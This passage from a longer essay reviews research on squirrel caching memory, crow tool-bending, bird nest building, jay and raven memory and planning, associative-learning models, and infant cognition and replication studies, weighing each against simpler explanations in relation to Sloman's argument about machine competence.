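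Difficulty explains only part of the gap. Only a few small teams work on robots that leap between branches, and there is less need for such robots because a drone can carry a camera to a treetop. The problem might look easier if it received as much money as chatbots do.

### Finding buried nuts

Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time in many places and dig them up over the following months. Biologists long assumed that the squirrels found the nuts by smell. In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) tested this assumption with eight hand-raised males in an outdoor enclosure of about 45 square metres.

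Each squirrel buried about ten hazelnuts there while alone. The researchers dug these up. Two, four or twelve days later, they buried fresh nuts in the same places and an equal number in places that other squirrels had chosen. They wore gloves, and the person burying the nuts did not know which places belonged to the squirrel about to be tested. A squirrel that relied on smell alone should have found the nuts equally well in both sets of places.

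Jacobs and Liman calculated the result expected by chance from only the nuts within the area that the squirrel had searched. After two days, roughly 73% of the nuts that squirrels dug up were on average their own, compared with about 57% expected by chance. The rest were in other squirrels' places. After four or twelve days, the squirrels' own nuts made up roughly 70% of those they dug up, compared with roughly 62% expected by chance. The squirrel did better than chance in 15 of 17 trials after the short delay and in 12 of 13 after the longer ones.

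These differences are not large, but the test was strict, because a squirrel that goes straight to its own nuts also concentrates its search area around them, which raises the level expected by chance. The squirrels preferred their own nuts even when another squirrel's nut was closer. They also used smell, since every squirrel dug up at least one nut that it had not buried.

Memory and smell require very different amounts of work from the brain. Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, distinguish four levels of navigation. The simplest is following a smell to its source, which an animal can do without knowing where anything is. The second is recognising a landmark or a direction, and the third is combining distance and direction to fix a particular point. The most advanced is using symbols, such as a paper map.

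To return to an unmarked spot in a field, a squirrel would have to memorise the exact location in a single visit, while burying the nut, and keep it separate from all the others. Jacobs and Liman's squirrels ran directly from one group of nuts to the next, and according to Scientific American they took a different path from the one they had followed when burying them, so they were not simply retracing their steps. But the enclosure had a floor of concrete blocks with painted numbers and letters, and six coloured blocks as landmarks. A squirrel might have remembered which landmarks its nuts were near, without anything like a mental map.

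A computer can easily store the coordinates of a million nuts on a cheap chip. It is harder to recognise the right patch of grass from a new direction after it has snowed, and to get there safely.

### How many nuts, and for how long?

Popular accounts often claim that squirrels remember much more than anyone has measured. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that animals exceed people in some of them. For example, he says a squirrel can remember the exact location of "several thousand acorns for years".

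Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* describes a field study by the biologist Isabel MacDonald, the longest test of memory for buried nuts covered here. Her grey squirrels remembered 24 nuts for up to 62 days, and her red squirrels seemed to have forgotten theirs after 34 days. She studied only a handful of animals.

| | Nuts per squirrel | Longest time | Squirrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Liman | about 10 | 12 days | 8 |
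| MacDonald | 24 | 62 days | a handful |
| Kelly's claim | several thousand | years | no study given |

Popular Science's *How squirrels actually find all their buried nuts* gives a similar range, with memory excellent for about two weeks and strong for up to two months.

Kelly's figure of thousands is realistic for the number of nuts a squirrel buries. Jacobs and Liman wrote that a wild grey squirrel may bury thousands, over an area a hundred times as large as the enclosure they used. But a squirrel doesn't have to remember them all, because it can smell some of them. It may also dig nuts up and bury them again during the winter, which would refresh its memory. A squirrel probably eats a nut at most eight or nine months after burying it, so it has little reason to remember one for years.

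The true capacity could still be far greater than 24. Jacobs and Liman said that their experiment did not test it. They tested squirrels on ten places in an area the size of a large room, a task that many people could probably do as well.

### Sorting the store and hiding it

People remember a long shopping list better if they group the items by type, such as fruit, vegetables and cleaning products. Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, asked whether fox squirrels also group the nuts they bury by type. They gave 45 wild squirrels on the Berkeley campus 16 nuts each (four each of almonds, hazelnuts, pecans and walnuts) and mapped where the squirrels buried them.

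Some squirrels received nuts one kind at a time, and others received them in mixed order. Some had to return to the same place for each nut, while others received the next nut wherever they had just buried one. The squirrels that returned to one place buried different kinds in largely separate areas, even when the nuts came in mixed order. The squirrels that received each nut where they had buried the last one did not sort mixed nuts. They seemed to follow a simpler rule of avoiding areas they had already used.

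Grouping would make the nuts easier to remember, but Delgado and Jacobs did not test whether the squirrels found sorted nuts more often. Sorting could also be a by-product of how squirrels space their nuts. Jacobs told Scientific American that squirrels carry each kind of nut a typical distance and bury it at a typical density. A squirrel that did only this would partly separate its nuts without organising its memory. Weight alone is a less likely explanation, because almonds and hazelnuts weigh almost the same and the squirrels still kept them mostly apart.

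Grey squirrels often turn their backs on would-be thieves while burying food, according to the British Trust for Ornithology's article *Saving for a rainy day*. People tend to call this deception, and it may mean that the squirrel understands what its rival can see. But a squirrel would gain just as much from a habit of turning away whenever another squirrel is near. Morgan's canon, the rule that behaviour should not be credited to a higher mental process if a lower one explains it, favours the simpler explanation, habit. It is also unclear whether grey squirrels find each other's nuts by remembering what they saw or by smell.

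### Puzzle boxes and carved nuts

Squirrels have buried nuts for millions of years, so natural selection could have equipped them with a special memory for it, but levers in a plastic box are new to them. The psychologist Pizza Ka Yee Chow and colleagues gave squirrels a box from which they could get hazelnuts by working levers. Discover reports that after a dozen trials the squirrels needed about two seconds. When they were then given a box of a different shape with the same kind of levers, they approached it cautiously, as they would a new object, but again had a nut within about two seconds. Chow was surprised to find that squirrels still remembered the solution 22 months later.

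This is good evidence of long memory, and better than the evidence for memory of buried nuts, but it concerns one solution that the squirrels had practised many times, not thousands of places they had visited once. The squirrels had also learned something about the levers that did not depend on how the box looked. They could have done this without understanding how a lever works. If the levers looked and felt the same, associative learning, which links an action to its outcome without any model of why, would be enough. A box in which the old movement pushed the nut out of reach would be a harder test.

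*Flying squirrels, hidden treasures* (Chow, 2023) describes two squirrel species in the rainforests of Hainan, China, that carve grooves into smooth nuts and wedge them into the forks between branches. The grooves hold the nuts in place, much like the joints a carpenter cuts in wood. The finished nut looks the same whether the skill is an inherited routine, like a spider's web-building, or each squirrel learns to fit the groove to the twig.

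Squirrels' memory for places seems to be less specialised than their burying behaviour. In an experiment that Jacobs and Liman cite, captive grey squirrels learned to look for seeds in covered dishes that differed in location, colour and smell. When the researchers separated these cues, the squirrels relied mostly on location. So they can use their memory for places to find food that somebody else has hidden, though still only to find food.

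Of these abilities, leaping comes closest to what Sloman meant by competence. When the researchers changed the branch, the distance and the height, much as Sloman moved his ladder, the squirrels coped within a few attempts and used the wall in a way nobody had planned. But this is competence at crossing gaps, and a squirrel that judges a springy branch well may not know what to do about a loose rung.

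## Tools, nests, memory and planning in birds

The flying squirrels of Hainan carve nuts to fit between twigs, but this may be an inherited routine. Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, seemed to do something harder when she bent a straight wire into a hook and lifted food out of a pipe with it. As far as anyone knew, she had never made a hook this way before.

Much of the best evidence that animals can make tools, remember events and prepare for the future comes from Betty's relatives in the crow family, the corvids. For most of this evidence, someone has also proposed a simpler explanation. Sloman's argument depends on animals having competences, so it matters whether a narrower ability would produce the same behaviour.

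### Betty's hook

In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell (the biologist who worked with Sloman) and Kacelnik (2002) gave two crows a choice between a hooked and a straight wire for lifting a small bucket of meat out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and used it to get the meat.

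The researchers then offered the pair only a straight wire, nine centimetres long. Betty got the food in nine trials, each time with a wire she had bent, and the male got it once, with a straight wire. To bend it, Betty wedged one end into sticky tape on the apparatus, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. In another seven trials, a bird dropped the wire into the pipe and could not get it back.

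Betty had used hooked wires before but had not seen anyone bend one. Her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Chimpanzees had repeatedly failed to unbend a piece of piping to reach an apple unless someone coached them. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, children also failed a similar task up to the age of five, and most succeeded only at eight.

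Fourteen years later, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, offered a less flattering explanation. They watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. Most held the stick under a foot and pulled it with the beak. One wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done with her wire.

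Betty may have had this routine before researchers caught her in the wild as a juvenile. Plant stems spring back, so a crow has to bend them well beyond the shape it wants. Pulling as vigorously on soft wire produces a pronounced hook.

Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that Betty understood what she was doing. In all but one case she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average, so she did not simply bend whatever she picked up. But she went on trying straight wires after hooks had worked several times, which is odd if she understood why a hook was necessary. (It was not completely pointless, as the male's one success shows.)

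Weir and Kacelnik later gave her strips of aluminium, some of which she had to straighten. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) reports that she straightened them appropriately in four of five trials. A habit of adding curves to sticks cannot explain the straightening, but she developed her techniques over several trials and may have learned some of them by trial and error.

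The researchers could have tested whether Betty bent wire out of habit by also giving her a task that a straight wire could solve. If she had bent the wire anyway, habit would be the better explanation. Rutz and colleagues consider rooks a more convincing case, because captive rooks have made hooks from wire and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food. But rooks might bend twigs when they build nests.

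### What is inherited, learned and copied in a nest

Sloman's list of impressive animals included nest-building birds. A male village weaver, an African bird about the size of a large sparrow, uses only his beak and feet to tear long strips from leaves and loop and knot them into a hanging nest with a roof.

Part of this skill is probably inherited. Captive zebra finches build a recognisable nest at their first attempt without any lessons, though they grew up in one. Practice also matters. In the 1960s, Nicholas and Elsie Collias raised young male village weavers without anything to weave. When these birds were given suitable material, they were much worse at weaving than other males their age at first, but they improved. Patrick Walsh, Susan Healy and colleagues filmed southern masked weavers in Botswana and found that the birds varied their technique from one nest to the next and dropped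 fewer blades of grass as they gained experience.

Experience also affects what birds build with. Ida Bailey and colleagues (2014) let male zebra finches build with either stiff or flexible string. After a short time with flexible string, the birds preferred the stiff kind. After completing a nest with either kind, they preferred stiff string more than before. This made sense, because a roofed nest took fewer pieces of stiff string.

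Lauren Guillette and colleagues (2016) showed that finches also copy. Males that had never built a nest watched another male build with material of a colour they disliked. They switched to his colour only if they knew him. Maria Tello-Ramos and colleagues (2024) found that neighbouring groups of white-browed sparrow-weavers in the Kalahari built differently shaped structures year after year, and that neither the weather nor genetic relatedness explained the differences.

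A bird could do all of this without picturing the finished nest. A finch could come to prefer stiff string because stiff string has more often stayed where the finch put it. The half-built nest can also guide the work. If a bird tends to push loose ends into gaps, each strip it adds changes where the next one will go. A test much like moving Sloman's ladder would be to damage a half-built nest in a way unfamiliar to the bird and see how well it copes.

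### What scrub jays remember

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it, as squirrels do, and researchers have studied whether they remember the event of hiding it. Remembering what is where might require only associative learning. *Episodic memory in animals?* gives the example of a rat that learns to press the left lever for water and the right one for food, which it can do without remembering any particular occasion. Remembering when something happened is better evidence that an animal remembers the event.

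In 1998, the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested this with peanuts and wax worms, which are moth larvae. Jays prefer the worms, but worms rot and peanuts keep. *Time in mind* explains that the researchers could control whether the jays learned that worms rot, because the birds were hand-raised. Each bird hid one food in one side of a tray of sand, hid the other food in the other side 120 hours later, and could search the tray four hours after that.

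| Hidden first | Hidden 120 hours later | Best choice after 4 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | Worms | Worms, which are still fresh |
| Worms | Peanuts | Peanuts, because the worms have rotted |

For the final tests, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand so the jays could not search by smell. Among the jays that had learned that worms rot, four of five looked first for worms when the worms were four hours old. When the worms were 124 hours old, all five looked first for peanuts. The researchers had secretly replaced another group's worms so that these birds always found fresh ones, and this group looked for worms first both times. So the jays that switched to peanuts had not just forgotten where the worms were.

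Episodic memory is a person's memory of events in their own life. Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' ability "episodic-like" memory because nobody can tell from a jay's behaviour whether it consciously relives past events.

In a later, harder experiment, jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days, they recovered the food from the first two trays and found that three-day-old crickets had gone bad, which had not happened before. On the sixth day, they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts. They had hidden those crickets before they learned how fast crickets rot, so they had to combine an old memory with new information.

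Even this does not require much reasoning. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes a simulated network of nerve cells that can do it. Seeing a tray activates a cell for the food hidden there. Each night, the connections change so that the tray will activate the next cell in a series, and after three nights a tray with crickets in it activates the cell for "cricket, three days old". Two unpleasant meals weaken the connection from that cell to searching. On the sixth day, the third tray activates the same cell, so the simulated bird mostly leaves the crickets alone.

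The brain could keep track of time in other ways. *Remembering the “when”* (Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories with a fixed timestamp, such as "five months after birth", from memories whose code changes as they age, such as "eight months ago". Several simple mechanisms of either kind could produce the jays' behaviour, and the paper proposes three kinds of experiment to tell them apart.

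### An attempt to repeat the jay experiment

A weakness of the original experiment was that it gave the jays only two places to search. A jay that avoided one would usually search the other, whether or not it remembered what was there. Some critics suggested that jays remember the locations of worms especially well at first and then gradually forget them.

Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, therefore used four trays. Each jay hid worms in one and pine nuts in another, and the other two stayed closed until the search. If the jays had just forgotten where the worms were, they should have spread their searches over all the other trays. Eleven jays started, but only four completed both tests. Most of the others would not store both foods in the trays, or stopped storing food altogether.

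After four hours, all four jays searched the worm tray first, which would happen by chance once in 256 attempts. After 76 hours, when the worms should have rotted, one searched the pine nut tray first, one the worm tray and two the trays where they had hidden nothing. Four more jays had completed only the 76-hour test. With them included, three of eight searched the pine nut tray first, about as many as expected from guessing.

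The total number of searches looked better, since the birds searched most for worms after the short delay and most for pine nuts after the long one, but with four birds this difference was not statistically significant. The clearest result came from separating searches in which the jays poked the beak straight down at one spot from those in which they swept it across the surface. The pokes depended on the food and the delay in a way that is unlikely to be chance.

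Worsfold and colleagues think the study adds confidence to the earlier findings, and it does add a little, mainly for the short delay. But the birds switched only weakly to the food that keeps, and that switch is the evidence that they remember when they stored the food. The case for this memory still depends mostly on the older experiments, many of which involved Clayton and her colleagues.

### Storing food for tomorrow

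Jays might also use their memories to plan. In 2007, Raby and colleagues let scrub jays spend their mornings in one of two compartments, one that always had food in the morning and one that never did. On the sixth evening, the jays could store food in both for the first time, and they put more in the compartment without breakfast. They had never recovered food stored there, so no earlier reward could have taught them to do this.

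The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that the jays might simply tend to store food where they had not seen any. This habit would spread food evenly, which helps protect it from thieves, and would not require thinking about the next day.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which planning and this habit would lead to opposite choices. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. After nine days, a compartment might have had peanuts twice and macadamias once, with macadamias due next. A jay that planned ahead would store peanuts there, to have both foods the next day, while one that evened out what it had seen before would store macadamias.

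The jays' behaviour fit neither planning nor Shettleworth's simpler explanation, which shows that the simpler explanation is not always right. In two experiments, their behaviour was best described as spreading food evenly over the compartments, regardless of what had been there. Perhaps the rotation was too complicated for them to learn, in which case the test is weak evidence about simpler planning. Some other findings about stored food are also uncertain. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* mentions that later work did not replicate some evidence that these jays adjust how they protect their food from thieves.

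The 2023 model by Brea and colleagues covers many more experiments (28, with 1,568 measurements). It combines hunger, the memory network and a tendency to store food again where storing it has been rewarded. A version that also planned by replaying past events did no better. With as many birds as the real experiments, about half of the simulated experiments, on average, reproduced the main statistical results. With ten times as many birds, this rose to between 85% and 90%, which suggests that small samples explain much of the disagreement.

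Clayton co-wrote this model, so the simpler explanation does not come only from her critics. The model still needs memory, though not the ability to imagine the future. When the researchers removed its memory network, it could no longer reproduce the results of the experiments on what, where and when. They also adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, because no single set could reproduce the large differences between experiments.

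### Ravens that choose a tool for later

Jays specialise in storing food, so a fairer test of general planning would use a task the species did not evolve to do. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to earn a good piece of food by dropping a stone into a box or giving a bottle cap to a person. The ravens also had five minutes with some useless objects. They then had to choose one object from a selection at a time when they could not use any of them. Fifteen minutes later, or 17 hours later in another test, a raven that had chosen the stone or the cap could use it to get food.

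The ravens mostly chose correctly, even when the selection included a small piece of food they could eat at once. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learner that cannot imagine the future.

The learner keeps two kinds of value in memory. If it perceives S, does B and then perceives S′, it updates them as follows:

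Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is how worthwhile it seems to do B when perceiving S, and w is the learned value of S itself. The inborn value u is 6 for the good food and zero for a stone or a box. Δ means "change in", and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α at 0.2, so each experience closes a fifth of the gap between the old value and the new evidence.

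The learned value w lets objects become rewarding. Animal trainers use this when they make a clicking sound before each treat. Eventually the animal works just to hear the click.

Suppose every v starts at 1, as in Lind's simulations, and every w starts at 0. This example leaves out the small cost that Lind attached to each action. On the first trial, the raven takes the stone and comes to the box. The box has no value yet, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. The raven then drops the stone in and gets the food. The value of using the stone rises to 1 + 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 2, and the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

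On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of taking it rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88. With each further trial, more of the food's value passes back through the box to the stone.

| Trials completed | Using the stone (v) | The box (w) | Taking the stone (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
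| 3 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 5.16 | 4.99 | 3.15 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

Eight trials was the minimum training the ravens received with the stone. Lind also assumed five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which lower the value of taking one from 1 to 0.33. To choose, the learner gives each option a probability in proportion to e^v. With one stone and three useless objects, the probability of taking the stone is

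e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3 × e^0.33) = 0.85

or 85%, compared with 25% by chance. The learner never thinks about what it will do with the stone in a quarter of an hour. It takes the stone because stones have become valuable, and they are still valuable after 17 hours. Lind compares this to a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket for a reward and does not forget how overnight.

The ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap, which bring the learned value of taking it to almost 6. If the small piece of food has a value of 2, the learner takes the cap about 97% of the time. It does so because the cap has the higher value, although the choice looks like self-control.

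Without the second equation, the learner fails. Food never comes immediately after taking the stone, so the stone's value keeps falling, reaching 0.17 after eight trials, and the learner chooses it 22% of the time. Researchers who reject associative learning as an explanation often have only this weaker version in mind.

Lind simulated 500 animals, using the same learning settings throughout. The results followed the main patterns in the raven study and in an earlier study in which apes chose tools for later use. They also reproduced the ravens' higher scores, because the ravens had received more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. Lind suggests that the real birds benefited from growing up among people and handling many objects, experience the simulated ones lacked.

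The simulation shows that ravens could have passed these tests without imagining the future, but not that they did. The ravens also kept receiving rewards during the tests, which gave them more chances to learn, so a test without rewards would be more informative.

Lind finds it strange that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at Go, while animal researchers consider it too weak to explain how crows behave. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Go program also searched ahead through possible moves, which Lind's learner can't do.

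### Morgan's canon and its critics

Researchers who propose such explanations, sometimes called killjoys, can appeal to Morgan's canon. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that explanations of behavior should prefer lower mental processes to higher ones. His terrier Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony discover the trick by accident and slowly get better at it, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

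Shettleworth defended such explanations in *Clever animals and killjoy explanations in comparative psychology* (2010). Her proposal about the jays' breakfast is typical because it identifies a specific habit that another experiment can test. People also do many complicated things through simple processes, so a killjoy explanation need not belittle the animal.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes supports associative explanations but not Morgan's canon. In *Simple minds* (2012), she criticised both researchers who never consider associative learning and those who assume it is the right explanation until someone disproves it. She argued that neither evolution nor simplicity justifies that assumption. In her view, researchers have to describe both explanations in enough detail that they predict different results, and then do the experiment. Amodio and colleagues did this with the jays, and the results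 supported neither explanation.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects to how researchers describe the higher process. He calls it "anthropofabulation" to compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought. For example, someone might deny that Betty understood hooks because she could not have known why they work, but most people could not say much about why they work either. The experiments on how well people understand zips and bicycles support Buckner. If people also choose tools mostly because those tools have worked before, associative learning in a raven is not evidence of a large gap between ravens and people.

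Some abilities do seem to require more than association. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, points out that chicks can walk around a barrier to reach something, even though they first have to move away from it, and can work out which of two screens could be hiding an object. These chicks had no relevant experience, so they could not have learned to do either from rewards.

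### The ant and the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but most of the complexity comes from the beach, because the ant is only heading for its nest and going around obstacles. Simon thought the complexity of people's behavior also comes largely from their environment.

If ravens and jays are like Simon's ant, their behaviour may be much easier to reproduce than it looks. Lind's two equations fit into a few lines of code. This would weaken Sloman's argument, because forecasters who overlooked the ravens would have overlooked something engineers could build fairly quickly.

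But the equations leave out most of what a raven has to do. In Lind's simulation of the stone task, the world contains six things, such as "tool" and "apparatus", and the raven has five possible actions, such as "take tool". A real raven sees the stone from a different angle and in different light each time, and has to recognise it before it can use any value it has learned. It also has to pick the stone up, carry it and get it into the hole.

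The equations cannot be applied directly to raw images. A black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 dots can take 2^10,000 forms, and a learner that kept a separate value for each would almost never see the same one twice. Brea and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model of jays. They do not simulate what the birds see or how they move, and they assume that the brain has already identified all the relevant objects.

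So a simple rule may work only because a rich perceptual system supplies it with the right categories. Simon's ant likewise seems simple partly because the story leaves out how it walks on loose sand. The problem isn't hopeless for engineers, since by 2015 AI systems that learn from rewards had reached human level in many video games, using neural networks to find the useful patterns on the screen. But a game screen is much simpler than an aviary, and pressing a button is much easier than handling a stone.

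The perceptual system's contribution also matters. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, point out that a cat in an unfamiliar house knows at once which surfaces it can walk on and where it can hide. They argue that no simple associative mechanism generalises so well. "This fits inside that" is harder to represent than "I can walk on this", because both objects can change, whereas the cat is always the one walking. Hummel and Heaton think that combining such relations is essential to human reasoning, and that it is unclear which corvid feats require it. Betty seems to have represented such a relation between her hook and her bucket's handle, unless she had only learned that curved things lift buckets.

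A learner also needs some abilities to start with. *How to build an information gathering and processing system* (Chappell, Demery and colleagues, 2012), which Sloman co-wrote, compares a New Caledonian crow with a robot exploring another planet. The robot's designers can't prepare it for every situation, but they have to give it some abilities, such as grasping a rock, or it may break before it learns anything. Young crows handle objects in fixed patterns that look like early versions of tool use, but they can still take several years to use tools as well as adults do. An engineer who copied only the crow's learning rule would need a substitute for both the inherited patterns and the years of practice.

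## What young children understand and how much experience it takes

Young children, like young crows, start with inherited abilities and then practise for years. Psychologists can ask a four-year-old what will happen next, but they have to infer what a baby expects from where it looks, what it reaches for and how it plays.

The amount of experience also matters to Sloman's argument. If a machine needs a million times as much experience as a child to learn the same thing, it may lack something that children have, and engineers would still have to find out what that is.

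### What babies expect of objects

In a typical experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap in a quiet room and watches events on a small stage or a screen, while researchers measure how long it looks. They often repeat one event until the baby gets bored, which usually means it looks for about half as long as it did at first. Then they show two new events, one of which breaks a rule, such as the rule that solid things cannot pass through each other. If babies look longer at the event that breaks the rule, the researchers infer that the babies expected the rule to hold.

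In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method to test object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them. Piaget had concluded that babies lack it until about eight or nine months, because younger babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Baillargeon and her colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the babies got bored. Then they put a box behind it. In one test the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already become bored with that movement.

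In 1992, Spelke and other colleagues tested whether babies expect solid objects not to pass through each other. Four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen, and when the screen went up, the ball was on the stage floor. The researchers then added a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. The babies looked longer when they found the ball on the floor, which it could have reached only by passing through the shelf, than when they found it on the shelf. Spelke explains such results by core knowledge, a set of early expectations about objects, agents, number and space that she believes are innate. But in a related experiment, four-month-olds did not look longer at a ball that had apparently stopped in mid-air, so expectations about gravity seem to develop later.

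A baby might look longer at something for other reasons. Susan Rivera and colleagues (1999) found that babies looked longer at the full swing of the drawbridge even with no box in the way, perhaps because there was more movement to watch, but Baillargeon had checked for this preference and found none. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tests rarely show which.

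Older children also fail tests that four-month-olds seem to pass. In 2000, Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and its top stuck out above the screen, showing which door to open. Two-year-olds mostly opened a wrong one. Three-year-olds did much better. Perhaps the younger children knew that the ball could not pass through the wall but could not use this while keeping track of the ball and choosing a door. Whatever the reason, a baby that looks longer at an impossible event does not yet have a competence in Sloman's sense, since it cannot use what it knows to get anything done.

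### Findings that other laboratories could not repeat

Most infant experiments have involved one laboratory and a few dozen babies. In 2015, researchers founded the ManyBabies consortium to repeat well-known experiments on a much larger scale. Its first project, in 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech adults use with them over ordinary adult speech, although a handful of laboratories found the opposite. According to McMillan and colleagues, the next three projects mostly found no effect or the opposite of the expected one.

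One of these projects studied how babies respond to helpers and hinderers. In the best-known set-up, described in *Variability in social reasoning*, a ball tries and fails to climb a steep hill, and then one shape pushes it to the top or another pushes it to the bottom. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom let babies of six and ten months reach for one of the two shapes, and 26 of 28 chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that babies have a moral sense before they can speak.

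Later results were much weaker:

- Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, used a puppet show in which 75% of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. They tried twice and could not repeat the result.
- Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants’ preference for prosocial others*, let 20 babies choose several times. The first choices resembled the earlier findings, but the babies did not keep choosing the helper.
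- Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies reached for the helper, exactly what guessing would give.

The ManyBabies project then tested the preference in 37 laboratories, and about 49% of the babies chose the helper. McMillan and colleagues say that the method, or even the COVID-19 pandemic, could explain this result, rather than the absence of a preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports some evidence for the preference, as babies of that age looked more at the helper in a scene with a ball instead of a hill. If the preference exists, it is small or appears only under particular conditions.

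The most recent failure to replicate is more relevant to AI. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up three-syllable phrases with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The babies then heard new syllables, some in the old pattern ("wo fe fe") and some in another ("wo fe wo"). In the first experiment, 15 of 16 babies listened longer to the new pattern, by 40% on average. Marcus concluded that babies can learn abstract rules, which he thought certain neural networks could not do. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 babies in 30 laboratories and included 650 of them in the analysis. It found strong evidence of no effect, and 30 of the 31 groups of babies showed no sign of having learned the rule. The babies' age, the testing method and whether they were growing up with more than one language made no difference.

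None of these projects tested object permanence or solidity, so those findings remain untested at this scale. Each result depends on its own stimuli and methods, so treating them as equally doubtful would be misleading, but effects from small samples often shrink.

Sloman's examples depend very little on them in any case, because anyone can watch a three-year-old stack cups or climb onto a chair to reach a shelf.

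### Blickets and exploratory play

By the age of three or four, children can work out what causes what from very few examples. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed this with a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on top of it. (The experimenter secretly controls it with a switch.)

In an experiment published in 2001, children saw a machine that lit up when blocks called "blickets" were put on it. In one task, block A set off the machine alone, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. In a comparison task, each block was put on the machine alone three times. A set it off every time, while B failed once and then worked twice. In both tasks, the machine lit up two of the three times B was on it, so a child who only counted would judge B the same way in both. But three- and four-year-olds mostly called B a blicket only in the comparison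 task, where it had set off the machine without A.

A later experiment by David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik is harder to explain by simple associative learning. Blocks A and B set off the machine together, and then the child sees A tried alone. If A fails, B must be the blicket. If A works, the chance that B is a blicket goes back to the proportion of blickets among blocks in general. A simple associative learner changes only the value of the block it sees on the machine, so the value of B would be the same in both cases. Preschoolers were much more willing to call B a blicket when A had failed. When A had worked, four-year-olds also took into account whether blickets were common or rare.

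Revised associative theories, in which the value of an absent block can also change, can explain part of this. The experiments also make the problem unusually simple. The experimenter picks out the blocks, puts them on the machine one at a time and draws the child's attention to the result, much as Lind's simulation started with part of the ravens' problem already solved.

In ordinary life, children have to produce their own evidence, and they seem to do this sensibly. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Some children saw each lever work separately. Others saw both levers pressed at once, so they couldn't tell which lever raised which toy. When the researchers then added a new box, the first group mostly played with the new one, while the second group spent more time with the old one.

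Babies may do something similar. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed either to pass through a wall or to roll off a ledge without falling. Babies who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang the car on the table, while those who had seen it stay in the air tended to drop it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that eight-month-olds who throw one toy after another from a highchair are testing whether gravity applies to everything. This may overstate what they are doing, since throwing toys is also fun and makes a parent come back.

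### Toddler theorems

Sloman was interested in something that these experiments do not measure. He used the term toddler theorem for facts such as the reversed order of the houses, which a child first finds out by trial and later sees must be so. Three of his examples are:

- A toy on a string does not move while the string is slack. The string has to straighten before the toy follows.
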